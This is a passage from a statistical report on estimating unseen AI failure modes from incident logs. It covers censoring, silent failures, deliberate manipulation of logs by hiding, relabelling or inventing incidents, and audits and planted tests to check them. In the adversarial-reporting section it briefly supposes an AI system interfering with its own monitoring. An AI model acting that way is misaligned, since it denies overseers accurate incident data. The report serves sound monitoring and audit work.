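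The shape of the log may also fail to show that some failure modes are much harder to log than others. Suppose the true probabilities follow a power law and the logging probabilities are unrelated to them. Multiplying each pⱼ by its logging probability then changes how many failure modes exceed a given small probability, but not the exponent of the tail. The company could therefore estimate α correctly and see a good fit despite the censoring.

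### A bound on the error

If the logging probabilities are similar, the error in the missing mass is limited. No published source appears to state the bound for this case, so the two-step derivation here is new. It uses odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. A missing mass of 21/201 corresponds to odds of 21/180, or about 0.117.

Under the qⱼ, the odds that an incident belongs to an absent failure mode are the sum of rⱼpⱼ over the absent modes divided by the same sum over the logged modes. The common denominator Σ rᵢpᵢ cancels. Each of these sums equals the corresponding sum of pⱼ times an average logging probability, in which common failure modes count for more. Hence

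odds from the log = true odds × (average r of absent modes / average r of logged modes)

Both averages lie between the lowest and highest logging probabilities, so their ratio lies between 1/γ and γ, where γ is the highest divided by the lowest. The odds are therefore wrong by a factor of at most γ.

If γ is 5, the true odds lie between 0.117/5 and 0.117 × 5, so the missing mass is between 2.3% and 37%. The table gives the range for other values of γ. The earlier example of six filters produced a ratio of 17.

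| Highest logging probability / lowest | Lowest possible missing mass | Highest possible missing mass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| 2 | 5.5% | 19% |
| 5 | 2.3% | 37% |
| 17 | 0.7% | 66% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 92% |

These ranges leave out the uncertainty in the 10.4%. Applying a ratio of 5 to both ends of its 95% interval, 6.6% to 15.0%, gives a wider range of 1.4% to 47%. A longer log would narrow the interval but not change the factor of 5.

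Survey statisticians have a closely related result. *Shape-constrained partial identification of a population mean* (Miratrix, Wager and Zubizarreta, 2017) describes a method by Peter Aronow and Donald Lee for a sample in which some people were up to γ times as likely to take part as others. The method finds the highest and lowest weighted averages possible when the weights differ by at most a factor of γ. When the outcome is yes or no, these bounds come from giving every "yes" γ times the weight of every "no", or the reverse, which multiplies or divides the odds by γ.

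The method needs some incidents whose failure mode is absent from the log, and the log contains none. Removing one incident at a time supplies them, because 20 of the 200 incidents have a failure mode that none of the other 199 share. These 20 give the Good-Turing estimate of 10%. Weighting them up or down by a factor of 5 applies the same bound to that estimate and gives a range of 2.2% to 36%.

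Miratrix and colleagues narrow such ranges by assuming a shape for the population distribution. Using mathematics test scores from 847 Aymara students in Chile and γ = 9, they found that the average score for all Aymara students could lie anywhere from 410 to 591. Assuming a symmetric distribution narrowed this range to 426–578. They note that plausible assumptions of this kind are less common for yes-or-no outcomes, so this approach is unlikely to tighten the bound on the missing mass.

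A company also has to justify its value of γ. *Sample-constrained partial identification with application to selection bias* (2019) describes bounded selection probabilities as an often reasonable assumption. This is easy to accept for people invited to join a study but much harder for failures, since an invented citation that satisfies the user may have almost no chance of being logged.

### Which way the error usually goes

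The ends of the range are extreme cases. The estimate would reach 37% only if every failure mode absent from the log had the lowest logging probability and every logged one had the highest. But the upper half of the range is usually more plausible, because a failure mode that is hard to log is more likely to be absent.

Suppose a system has 200 equally common failure modes, 100 with a logging probability of 0.5 and 100 with a logging probability of 0.1. A log of 200 incidents would miss about 19 of the easily logged modes and 72 of the others. The true missing mass would be about 45%, but the Good-Turing estimate would average about 28%. The estimated odds would be too low by a factor of 2.2, which is within the limit of 5 but large enough to mislead.

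The same holds, on average, whenever logging probabilities are unrelated to how common the failure modes are. The estimate can instead be too high if rare failures are more likely to be logged than common ones, for example because staff write up anything strange but treat familiar failures as routine. The absent modes, which are mostly rare, would then have above-average logging probabilities.

There is no such ambiguity about the novel-failure rate. The log gives the true rate multiplied by the average logging probability of the absent modes, so

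true novel-failure rate = 2.1 per million / average r of absent modes

The corrected estimate can never be below 2.1 per million. If the unlogged modes have logging probabilities between 0.1 and 0.5, it lies between 4.2 and 21 per million. The logging probabilities of the 40 logged modes do not affect the estimate, so evidence that the company records familiar failures well helps only if unfamiliar failures are about as easy to record.

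Censoring also weakens limits on the frequency of the most common unseen failure mode. The Pitman-Yor limit for the example log was 2.4% of incidents, and by the same argument about odds, a ratio of 5 raises it to 11%. Colombi and colleagues stress that police data on covert organisations are incomplete, so this matters for the investigation they analyse. If members of one branch were five times as hard to identify as everyone else, the limit of 3.7% for the largest missing branch would become 16%. A stopping rule based on the lower figure could end the investigation too early.

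### Silent failure modes

If the lowest logging probability is zero, γ is infinite and the bound allows any missing mass up to 100%. Such failure modes are silent, and a simple comparison shows that no log can reveal how common they are:

- World A has no silent failure modes, and each mode j has probability pⱼ.
- World B has a silent failure mode with probability s, and each other mode j has probability (1 − s)pⱼ.

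The factor 1 − s appears in both the numerator and the denominator of qⱼ, so it cancels. For a given number of logged incidents, the two worlds produce every possible log with the same probability, whatever the value of s. They also log incidents at the same rate per session if the total incident rate in World B is higher by a factor of 1/(1 − s).

The table shows three worlds that fit the example log equally well. It assumes that the company logs every incident that is not silent.

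| Silent share of incidents, s | Incidents per million sessions | Missing mass | Novel failures per million sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 10.4% | 2.1 |
| 50% | 40 | 55% | 22 |
| 90% | 200 | 91% | 182 |

The log is equally probable under every value of s, so the posterior for s is identical to the prior. They differ only if the prior ties s to something the log can measure, for example through a firm belief about the total incident rate. The estimate of s then depends on that belief.

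If the reviewer thinks s is equally likely to be 0% or 50%, her estimate of the missing mass for the example log is the average of 10.4% and 55%, or about 33%. If the log grew until it contained every failure mode that can be logged, the estimate would fall to 25% and stay there. All of that 25% would come from her prior. When the company fits a Pitman-Yor process to the log in the usual way, it also makes an assumption about s, which is that s is zero.

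The same thing happens in a model built for imperfect detection. Bernaciak and Griffin (2025), in *A General Purpose Approximation to the Ferguson-Klass Algorithm*, consider infinitely many animal species, each with its own probability x of living at a site and its own probability d of being seen on a visit to a site where it lives. After K visits to each of n sites, the prior for species that nobody has seen is multiplied by

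[x(1 − d)ᴷ + (1 − x)]ⁿ

which is the probability of missing such a species every time. With 10 sites and five visits to each, as in their simulation, a species that lives at 60% of sites has a 0.6% chance of going unseen if d is 0.2. The chance is 74% if d is 0.01. If d is zero, the factor is exactly 1, and the posterior for such species is the prior.

Repeated visits supply some information about species that are hard to see but not invisible. *Bayesian Non-Parametric Detection Heterogeneity in Ecological Models* (Turek, Wehrhahn and Gimenez, 2020) uses a Dirichlet process to sort animals or sites into groups with different detection probabilities. In the paper's simulations, this method handled unequal detection more reliably than models with a single detection probability or a fixed number of groups. The data include failed attempts to detect an animal between successful ones. An ordinary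 incident log has no such record of failed detections, because each incident happens once and the company either records it or fails to.

No published method appears to use the log alone to correct a Pitman-Yor estimate of the missing mass for unequal logging probabilities, and there are good reasons not to expect one. *Predicting discovery rates of genomic features* (2014) reports the argument that if some rabbits are harder to trap than others, an unbiased estimate of their number requires prior knowledge of how the chances of capture vary.

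Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021), in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, reach a similar conclusion even for data from several overlapping lists, such as records of civilians killed in the Kosovo war. Two models can fit the lists equally well and give arbitrarily different totals because they make different assumptions about the people missing from every list. Researchers cannot use the lists to test those assumptions, and more data of the same kind does not remove the uncertainty. If nobody can justify an assumption for the case at hand, Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues recommend giving no estimate.

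An operator deciding whether to widen access may find that advice hard to follow, because in practice giving no estimate often means acting as if s were zero. Stating a range of values for s, labelled as an assumption, is more honest than reporting only the 10.4%. But the operator should not present the resulting average as something learned from the log.

Knowing how many incidents are lost would help somewhat, even without knowing which ones. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) gives the example of a survey of homeless people in which researchers could find only some of the participants six months later. Charles Manski showed in 1989 that such data can put limits on the average for the whole group, though they do not determine it. If the company knows that it logs 20% of all incidents, the missing mass is 10.4% among those and anything from 0% to 100% among the rest,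 so the overall figure is between 2.1% and 82%. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, suggest using Manski's approach with AI incident databases, but the total number of incidents is rarely known for a public database.

### Severity thresholds

Many logs include only incidents above some threshold of harm. There appears to be no published analysis of how this affects species-sampling estimates, but the formula for unequal loss applies. The logging probability rⱼ is then the share of mode j's incidents that exceed the threshold.

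If severity is unrelated to the failure mode, a threshold is a case of equal loss, and the missing mass estimate stays valid for the shorter log. In the spread-out version of the example log, a threshold that removed half of the incidents at random would leave about 14 singletons among 100 incidents, and the Good-Turing estimate would rise from 10% to 14%. The increase is correct, because a log of 100 incidents misses more failure modes than a log of 200.

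Severity usually depends on the failure mode, and modes that never cause serious harm are never logged. The 10.4% estimate is then probably too low for all incidents. It remains valid for serious incidents alone, which may be all an insurer with a high deductible needs.

A severity threshold discards warnings even of serious incidents. Suppose a failure mode causes 1% of incidents, and 99% of those are near misses. After 1,000 incidents, a complete log would almost certainly contain the failure mode, but a log restricted to serious harm would have about a 10% chance of containing it. The first serious case would therefore probably look like a novel failure, even though the same failure mode had already caused about ten near misses.

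### Dropping unconfirmed reports

An editor may reasonably distrust a failure mode that only one person has reported. If the company deleted every failure mode with only one incident, the example log would shrink to 180 incidents in 20 failure modes. No singletons would remain, so the Good-Turing estimate would be zero.

The true missing mass would go up, because the 20 deleted modes would be missing from the log too. Good's method estimates their total probability from the five modes seen twice, as 2 × 5/200, or 5%, and the Pitman-Yor rule gives the same figure. Adding this to the original 10% gives a missing mass of about 15%. With α = 0.5 and θ = 1, the Pitman-Yor estimate from the shortened log is only 6.1%. Refitting the parameters makes the underestimate worse, because the best fit is then a Dirichlet process, which gives 3.0%.

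Biologists have this problem because some software deletes singletons automatically. Cassol, Ibañez and Bustamante (2025) note in *Key features and guidelines for the application of microbial alpha diversity metrics* that DADA2, a program that removes sequencing errors, discards every sequence that appears only once in a sample. They warn against using its output to estimate the probability of unseen microbes. They compared 4,596 stool samples using a program that keeps singletons.

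Keeping every report can also distort the estimate. Chiu and Chao (2016), in *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors*, note that singletons, many of them false, can make up more than 60% of the species in a sample, which makes the unseen part look far too large. They propose ignoring the observed number of singletons and estimating the true number from the numbers of species seen two, three and four times. In the spread-out version of the example log, these numbers are five, three and two, so the method estimates about seven singletons, when the true number is 20.

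The result is unstable with such small counts. A later study of insects, *A shortcut to sample coverage standardization in metabarcoding data*, adjusted the method because it sometimes gave negative values when data were sparse. The company would do better to keep unconfirmed reports in the log, marked as unconfirmed, so that it could calculate the estimate with and without them.

"Unconfirmed" can also mean that only one source reported an incident. An editor who deletes such incidents may remove all nine incidents of a failure mode if each had a single source. The loss then depends on how much attention each kind of failure attracts, and the odds bound applies.

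### Reporting delay

Unlike the other losses, those caused by delay may be temporary, since an incident missing from the log today may appear next year. Until it appears, it counts as missing, and the formulas above again give the effect on the estimate.

If delays are unrelated to the failure mode, the missing mass estimate still holds, but the estimated rate of novel failures is too low. Suppose the 10 million sessions were spread evenly over a year and every report took 170 days to arrive, the average delay that Abraham and colleagues found for autonomous vehicles. The year-end log would lack the most recent 47% of incidents. The 200 logged incidents would come from only 5.3 million sessions, so the novel-failure rate would be 3.9 per million sessions instead of 2.1.

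Any failure modes that take much longer to come to light distort the estimate in the same way as new failure modes after a model update. If these slow modes caused 20% of incidents and none had yet surfaced, the true missing mass would again be about 28%.

Logging delays can also make a system seem to be improving when it isn't. If a company plots its failure modes by the date each first occurred, the latest months will show few new ones even if the system still fails in new ways as often as before. The plot is most misleading just after a model update, because any failure modes the update introduced have had little time to reach the log.

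## What adversarial reporting does to the estimate

Incidents can go missing from a log by accident, because nobody noticed them or a report came late. People can also distort the log on purpose, and they can read it first to find the entries that matter most to the estimate. The earlier bound on the odds does not cover this case, because it assumes that each failure mode's logging probability is fixed in advance. Someone with access to the finished log can see which failure modes occurred once and delete only those.

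### Who has a reason to distort a log

A developer that faces lawsuits or regulation would like novel failures to look rare. It could leave them out, describe them as failures of a familiar kind, or hide them among trivial repeats. Allmendinger and colleagues note a milder example of misleading disclosure, in which Meta added AI agents to the risks in its financial filings without acknowledging that the risk had already materialised.

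A developer may have an interest in hiding incidents, while a competitor has the opposite interest and could report failures that never happened. Users who want compensation would probably copy a failure that has already led to a payment, which adds repeats to the log, while users who want attention have more reason to invent something new. Attackers might flood the log with false reports so that reviewers overlook a real attack. An AI system that interfered with its own monitoring would affect the estimate in the same way as a developer hiding incidents.

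Attackers can also distort the estimate by causing real failures of their choice, even when every report is true and none is missing.

### Cruise's crash reports

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. Its detection system did not register that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (2024) describes what Cruise told the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

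Cruise staff did not mention the dragging when they described the crash to NHTSA the next morning. They tried to show a video of the crash, but technical problems kept the part with the dragging from playing. Cruise's written report that afternoon also left out the dragging, although it had to cover events after the crash. Cruise gave NHTSA a copy of the video the same day, but did not correct the omission in its next report, ten days after the crash. In 2024 Cruise admitted responsibility for providing a false record and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. NHTSA had already fined it $1.5 million for incomplete reporting, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*.

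The reports disclosed the crash but hid the part that made it unusual. A reviewer who read only the written account would probably have filed it with other collisions, and the log would have had no failure mode for a car that drags someone it has failed to detect. In the example log, misfiling one such singleton lowers the Good-Turing estimate only from 10% to 9.5%. A single false report can therefore conceal a very serious failure and hardly affect the estimate, so a person who wants to change the estimate noticeably has to alter more entries.

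### Four manipulations of the example log

The table shows the effects of altering the example log in four ways. "Known" failure modes here are the 20 that have occurred more than once, and the Pitman-Yor column keeps α = 0.5 and θ = 1.

| Manipulation | Incidents | Failure modes | Singletons | Good-Turing | Pitman-Yor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 40 | 20 | 10% | 10.4% |
| Hide the 20 singletons | 180 | 20 | 0 | 0% | 6.1% |
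| Relabel them as known failure modes | 200 | 20 | 0 | 0% | 5.5% |
| Add 800 repeats of known failures | 1,000 | 40 | 20 | 2.0% | 2.1% |
| Invent 20 new failure modes | 220 | 60 | 40 | 18% | 14% |

Hiding the singletons and relabelling them have almost the same effect on the estimates. In both cases the estimate falls while the true missing mass rises to about 15%, as with deleting unconfirmed reports. Relabelling is harder to detect because it leaves all 200 incidents in the log, so the total would still agree with any separate count, such as the number of complaints that customer service received.

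The Pitman-Yor estimate moves less than the Good-Turing estimate in three of the four cases. With α and θ fixed, each failure mode adds 0.5 to the Pitman-Yor numerator, whether it has occurred once or 38 times. Removing 20 of the 40 modes therefore cuts that numerator by about half, while the Good-Turing numerator falls to zero.

The 800 repeats affect the two estimators almost identically because they change only the number of incidents. They also shrink the 95% interval for the missing mass from 6.6–15.0% to 1.3–3.1%, which makes the result look more precise even though the false reports contain no information about rare failures.

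Padding the log with 800 repeats has a drawback for a developer, since it lowers the share of novel failures but not their rate. The log now shows 100 incidents per million sessions instead of 20, and 2.1% of 100 is still 2.1 novel failures per million. Hiding or relabelling the singletons lowers that rate to 1.1 per million, and inventing 20 failure modes raises it to 3.1. The repeats would therefore mislead an analyst who reports only the missing mass, but they would not mislead an insurer who prices the rate, at least about novel failures.

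### Refitting α

Part of this apparent robustness comes from keeping α fixed at 0.5. A company would usually estimate α and θ from the log, so the manipulation would affect the parameters too. The next table uses the spread-out version of the example log and puts all 800 repeats in its most common failure mode. The third column uses the best-fitting values of both parameters. The last column keeps θ = 1 and sets α to the number of singletons divided by the number of failure modes, a simple estimate that Ben-Hamou and colleagues justify for power-law tails.

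| Manipulation | α and θ fixed | Both refitted | α from the singleton ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.4% | 9.4% | 10.4% |
| Hide the 20 singletons | 6.1% | 3.0% | 0.6% |
| Relabel them as known failure modes | 5.5% | 2.6% | 0.5% |
| Add 800 repeats of known failures | 2.1% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Invent 20 new failure modes | 14% | 17% | 19% |

Without the singletons, the best fit is a Dirichlet process, so the company would conclude that the system has a light tail. Hiding the singletons now cuts the estimate by two thirds instead of two fifths. The 95% interval ends below 6%, so it excludes both the original 10% and the true 15%. Inventing 20 failure modes raises the best-fitting α from about 0.35 to 0.60.

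The last column nearly reproduces the Good-Turing results because, when α is the number of singletons divided by k, αk equals the number of singletons. The Pitman-Yor formula then becomes (θ + singletons)/(θ + n), and the small contribution of θ is the only protection left.

The 800 repeats seem harmless to the fit only because they all go to one failure mode. If the manipulator instead spreads them over the 20 known modes in proportion to their counts, the best-fitting α drops to about 0.23 and the estimate to 1.2%.

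Adversarial reporting distorts longer forecasts more because they depend more heavily on α. With both parameters refitted in each case, the forecast for the next 1,000 incidents is about 48 new failure modes from the original log, about 10 if someone hides the 20 singletons, and about 115 if someone invents 20 new failure modes.

A company could limit this damage by fixing α in advance, but it would then also ignore the evidence about the tail in an honest log. That evidence is already weak, since 200 incidents are consistent with values of α between 0 and 0.58.

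### Why manipulation is cheap

The example log has 20 singletons, which make up 10% of its entries. A manipulator can bring the Good-Turing estimate to zero by relabelling ten of them, each to match a different one of the other ten. This changes 5% of the entries and leaves ten failure modes with two incidents each in place of the singletons. Filing one false duplicate of each singleton also brings the estimate to zero, and takes 20 extra reports but no access to existing entries. After those duplicates, the Pitman-Yor estimate is 9.5% if α and θ stay fixed and 6.0% if the company refits them.

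Changing the label of one incident changes the number of singletons by at most two. If someone changes c labels in a log of n incidents, the Good-Turing estimate can move by at most 2c/n. In the example log, changing five labels could put the estimate anywhere between 5% and 15%.

The share of entries a manipulator has to alter falls as the log grows. Under a power law, the number of singletons grows like n^α, so their share of the log shrinks like n^(α−1). With α = 0.5, a log 100 times as long as the example would have about ten times as many singletons, or 200 among 20,000 incidents. Altering 100 labels, 0.5% of the log, would remove them all. Under a Dirichlet process, which has a lighter tail, the number of singletons settles near θ, so with θ = 14.8 a manipulator would have only about 15 singletons to remove, however long the log became.

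By the same arithmetic, a small, constant rate of false reports causes a larger relative error as the log grows. Suppose 1% of all reports each describe an invented failure mode that nobody mentions again. A log of 200 incidents would contain two false singletons and 20 real ones. A log of 20,000 would contain about 200 of each, which doubles the estimate. A log of 2 million would contain 20,000 false singletons and about 2,000 real ones.

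### Spurious singletons in DNA sequencing

Biologists face the same problem from accidental errors. When a sequencing machine misreads DNA, the result often looks like a microbe that nobody has seen before. Chiu and Chao simulated samples from 2,000 species in which each individual had a 10% chance of being recorded as a false new species. The number of singletons kept rising as the sample grew, whereas in error-free samples it eventually fell. They suggest using this pattern to test for errors when the data show how the singleton count changed as the sample grew.

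In a real data set of 9,988 viral sequences from pig faeces, 8,025 were singletons. Correcting the singleton count gives an estimate of only about 2,831 genuine singletons, which lowers the estimated missing mass from 80% to 59%.

Estimates of the total number of species are even more sensitive to the singleton count. A common one, Chao1, takes the number of species observed and adds the square of the number of singletons divided by twice the number of species seen exactly twice. The correction lowers this estimate from 62,057 to 10,261 species for the pig sample, and from 70,299 to 7,134 for a second sample, from reclaimed water, so the pig sample becomes the richer one. Nobody knows the true totals, and two other methods gave about 2,000 and 846,000 species for the pig sample, which suggests that the data can't narrow the range much once the singletons are in doubt. In the spread-out version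 of the example log, inventing 20 failure modes would raise the Chao1 estimate of unseen modes from about 40 to about 160.

One might respond by ignoring the singleton count. *Species richness estimation with high diversity but spurious singletons* (Willis, 2016) used simulated communities of 5,000 species to test a method that does this. Its typical error was about 83 species whatever happened to the singletons. The Chao1 error was 6 species when the count was right, 264 when the count was doubled, and 163 when 80% of the singletons were missing. Ignoring the singletons therefore avoided the largest errors, but made the error about 14 times as large when the count was right. Willis concludes that estimating the number of species without a reliable singleton count is "essentially impossible", and recommends the method only as a check on other estimates.

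A developer who hides singletons has the same effect on the estimate as software that deletes them. Deng, Umbach and Neufeld (2024), in *Nonparametric richness estimators Chao1 and ACE must not be used*, warn that deleting singletons makes the usual estimates of the number of species meaningless.

Chiu and Chao's correction would give some warning of hidden singletons. For the spread-out version of the example log, it predicts about seven singletons, so finding none would be suspicious. But the honest log has 20, so a warning could easily be false. The correction also relies on the numbers of failure modes seen two, three and four times, so a competitor who reports each invented failure twice corrupts those counts without adding any singletons.

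Even an accurate correction gives the number of false singletons without identifying them. The insect study *A shortcut to sample coverage standardization in metabarcoding data* deletes the calculated surplus at random. That may be acceptable when only the total matters, but a company that deleted failure reports this way would discard genuine warnings.

Another option is to build the excess into the prior. In *Contaminated Gibbs-type priors*, Camerlenghi, Corradin and Ongaro (2021) assume that a fraction β of observations follows an ordinary process such as Pitman-Yor, and that each remaining observation has its own category, which can never recur. They report that standard priors give severely biased parameter estimates on data with many such one-off observations.

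If this model correctly assigned 20 of the 40 singletons in the log with invented failures to the second room, the remaining 200 incidents would again give a 10.4% chance that the next genuine incident is new. But it is hard to know that the number is 20, because a heavier tail could also produce extra singletons. The ordinary Pitman-Yor fit accounts for them this way, by raising α to 0.60. The model would also assign a real failure to the second room if its cause could arise only once, and it has no way to represent singletons that someone has removed.

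### What theory says about corrupted samples

Computer scientists have studied how well anyone can learn a set of probabilities when an adversary controls part of the data. Acharya, Sun and Zhang (2021), in *Robust Testing and Estimation under Manipulation Attacks*, consider an adversary who sees all n observations and then changes a fraction ε of them at will. They measure the error by total variation distance, the largest difference between the true and estimated probability of any group of categories. In the worst case, the best possible error is proportional to

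√(number of categories / n) + ε

More data shrinks the first term but doesn't change ε. The proof relies on how many entries an adversary must change to make one system's log look like another's. Suppose a failure mode causes 1% of incidents and the developer can rewrite 2% of the entries. In a long log, the developer could almost always relabel every incident of that failure mode. This would make the failure mode silent, because no method of analysis could distinguish the altered log from that of a system that never fails in this way.

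This theorem is about learning all the probabilities when the number of possible categories is fixed. It does not directly give the error for the missing mass, but a constant error of ε is especially damaging there because the missing mass shrinks as the log grows.

There is less work on unseen categories. In *Support Estimation with Sampling Artifacts and Errors*, Chien, Milenkovic and Nedich (2020) estimate the number of categories when each observation may vanish or appear several times, and describe their method as the first for this problem. In their model, the number of copies of each observation follows a Poisson distribution. If its mean is 1, about seven of the 20 incidents behind the singletons in the example log would vanish, seven would appear once and five would look like repeated failures. The method did clearly better than adapted versions of methods designed for error-free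 data on simulated data, Shakespeare's plays and about 4,100 coronavirus genomes. It assumes that copies and losses occur at random and that their average rate is known, so it suits accidental duplicates better than deliberate ones.

The unavoidable error is smaller when the data come from many sources and most of them are honest. In *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, Qiao and Valiant (2017) assume that each source supplies a batch of m observations and that a fraction ε of the sources may report anything. The unavoidable error is then proportional to ε/√m instead of ε. Frequencies in an honest batch vary by chance by an amount proportional to 1/√m, so a source that lies by much more than that stands out.

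Their own algorithms were slow, but *Optimal Robust Learning of Discrete Distributions from Batches* (2019) gives one that runs in a fraction of a second. In its simulations, the estimates were nearly as good as those of someone who knew which batches to discard, with up to 49% of the batches false. *Efficient and Optimal Learning of Discrete Distributions with Person-Level Privacy* (2026) aims for an error only slightly larger than the theoretical minimum.

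If 100 companies each contributed 100 incidents and ten of the companies lied, Qiao and Valiant's formula would give an error of about 1 percentage point, ignoring constant factors, compared with 10 points for a single pool of reports. That is a large improvement for common failure modes, but a 1-point error may still be too large for the missing mass. With α = 0.5 and θ = 1, the example log's estimate of that mass should fall to about 1.5% after another 10,000 incidents. The method also needs the honest companies' incidents to follow nearly the same probabilities, which might be the case if they run the same assistant for similar customers. Any difference between them adds to the error. The method can't protect a log that one developer controls, because that log is a single source.

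### Attackers who look for new failures

Even if every report is true and complete, some incidents may come from attackers who search for failures the company has not seen. They may read published incidents, try variations, and move on when the company fixes a weakness. This behavior violates exchangeability, because what they try next depends on the incidents already in the log.

If such attackers began causing 30% of incidents, always through failure modes absent from the log, the chance that the next incident shows a new failure mode would be 30% plus 10.4% of the remaining 70%, or about 37%. The estimate from the existing log would still be about 10%. A longer log of ordinary use would not help, because it doesn't show how many attackers will arrive or how skilled they are.

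Other attackers may produce the opposite pattern by using one working exploit hundreds of times. If this adds 800 real incidents to the example log, the counts are the same as with 800 fabricated repeats, and the estimate again falls to about 2%. That estimate may be correct while the attack continues. Once the company blocks the exploit, the attacker has to try something else, and the low estimate can't be used to predict what happens then.

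*Just Wing It* (2024) shows that when each observation depends on the one before, as it does with such repetition, the Good-Turing estimator can have a bias that never disappears, however long the sequence. For example, an attacker might repeat the previous exploit 90% of the time and otherwise pick one at random from 10,000. After 200 incidents, the log would contain about 21 exploits. Only about two would appear just once, because the attacker would have to switch to an exploit and then switch away at the next incident. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next incident uses a new exploit would therefore be about 1%. The actual chance would be about 10%, and the exploits missing from the log would account for 99.8% of the attacker's choices in the long run.

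*Just Wing It* develops an estimator that converges to the right answer for sequences of this kind, but only if the rule linking one observation to the next stays the same. An attacker who reacts to patches, published reports and the whole history of earlier attempts doesn't follow such a rule.

A failure that ordinary users would trigger once in a billion sessions adds almost nothing to the missing mass, and the company could run its assistant for years without seeing it. But an attacker who finds the right input can cause that failure in every session. So even a correct estimate that novel failures are very rare in ordinary use is little evidence about whether a determined attacker will find one.

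## What can restore a valid estimate

A company can't tell from its incident log alone how many incidents are missing. It needs other data, such as a sample of sessions reviewed regardless of complaints. It can use such data to correct for censoring and find some missing or false entries, but not to predict what a determined attacker will try next.

### Random audits

In a random audit, the company picks sessions at random and reviewers examine each one in full. Suppose again that ordinary logging catches a fifth of all incidents, so the log shows 20 failures per million sessions when the true number is about 100. About one session in 10,000 then contains a failure, and reviewers need to examine about 30,000 sessions for a 95% chance of finding at least one. At ten minutes per session, that would take 5,000 hours.

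Estimating a rate takes more than one incident. The standard error of a count is roughly its square root, so you need 25 incidents to get a standard error of 20% of the count.

| Failures per million sessions | Sessions for a 95% chance of finding one | Sessions for a standard error of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30,000 | 250,000 |
| 10 | 300,000 | 2.5 million |
| 2 | 1.5 million | 12.5 million |

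Suppose the company closes its log and then audits 1 million later sessions while ordinary logging continues. The reviewers find 100 incidents, and ordinary logging caught 20 of them. The logging probability is therefore about 20%, with a 95% interval of 13% to 29%.

The reviewers can also count how many of the 100 incidents belong to failure modes absent from the closed log. If ten do, the novel-failure rate is about 10 per million sessions, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 18. This count requires neither a prior nor a logging probability, and it includes silent failure modes if the reviewers recognise them. The incidents have to come from sessions after the original 10 million. Any incident logged during those 10 million belongs to a logged failure mode by definition, so using those sessions would make the count too low.

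The audit can also be used to reweight the log itself. Let failure mode j occur λⱼ times per million sessions and have logging probability rⱼ. If incidents occur independently at a constant rate, the mode is absent from a log of T million sessions with probability e^(−rⱼλⱼT), and it is a singleton with probability rⱼλⱼT × e^(−rⱼλⱼT). Dividing the second probability by rⱼT gives λⱼ times the first, which is the mode's expected contribution to the novel-failure rate. Hence

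novel-failure rate ≈ (1/T) × sum of 1/rⱼ over all singletons

If every rⱼ is 1, this gives 20/10, or 2 per million, as before. Now suppose the audit shows that ordinary logging recorded 16 of 40 conspicuous incidents but only 4 of 60 inconspicuous ones. The logging probabilities are then 0.4 and 1/15. If eight of the log's singletons are conspicuous and 12 are inconspicuous, the estimate is (8/0.4 + 12 × 15)/10, or 20 novel failures per million sessions. Dividing 2 by the overall logging probability of 20/100, or 0.2, would have given only 10.

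Most of that estimate depends on four logged incidents. The result would have been 38 per million if ordinary logging had caught two of the 60, and 14 per million if it had caught six. Reweighting also assumes that all failure modes within a group have the same logging probability, including those nobody has logged. The direct count does not need this assumption, so it can be used to check the reweighted estimate. If that estimate is right, about 20 of the 100 audited incidents should belong to unlogged failure modes.

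A company can save work by reviewing a larger share of suspicious sessions than of others. Suppose an automated monitor flags 10,000 of 10 million sessions, and these contain 500 of the 1,000 incidents. Reviewing 2,000 flagged sessions would turn up about 100 incidents, each representing five. Reviewing 30,000 unflagged sessions would probably turn up one or two, each representing 333. But there is a 22% chance of finding none there, and the company would then estimate a total of about 500, half the true number. The audit is meant to catch failures that the monitor misses, and finding them still takes many reviews.

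All of this assumes that reviewers recognise failures. An AI model could read a million sessions much faster than people, but if it resembles the assistant, it may accept citations that the assistant invented.

### Planted test incidents

Planting failures takes less work than reading a million sessions, and it also measures logging probabilities. The company inserts failures of its own making and counts how many reach the log. If 20 of 100 planted failures do, the estimated logging probability is 20%, with the same interval of 13% to 29%. The company then divides the rate from the log by this probability.

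The calculation assumes that planted failures are as easy to notice as real ones. That is difficult to arrange because a failure is logged only after several steps, and the first is often a user noticing it. A company will rarely want to mislead real users for a test, so it may plant complaints instead. If users notice half of all failures and staff log 40% of complaints, the planted complaints would give an estimated logging probability of 40%, when the true probability is 20%.

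Planting failures also can't measure the probability that a failure nobody thought to plant would be logged, and the correction to the novel-failure rate requires that probability. Asking outsiders to design the test helps a little, because the planted failures are then new to the staff who review them.

Developers already test their monitors in related ways. The blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an OpenAI statement that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, recently stress-tested the company's monitoring. A stress test can show that a monitor misses certain behaviour, but because the test is designed to defeat the monitor, it doesn't measure what share the monitor misses in ordinary use.

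### Comparing two logs

If two logs cover the same sessions, their overlap indicates how much both have missed. Suppose the company's log contains 200 incidents, a separate file of customer complaints contains 150, and 30 incidents appear in both. The company's log therefore caught 30 of the 150 complaints, or 20%. If it caught 20% of all incidents, there were 200/0.2, or 1,000. The general formula is

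total incidents ≈ first list × second list / overlap

Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. Das and Kennedy (2021), in *drpop*, trace its earliest known use to John Graunt in the 1600s. The method requires that being on one list not affect the chance of being on the other. In Das and Kennedy's example of two hospitals, a patient treated at one is less likely to visit the other, so the overlap is too small and the estimated total too large. Likewise, customers who complain to support may not press the feedback button.

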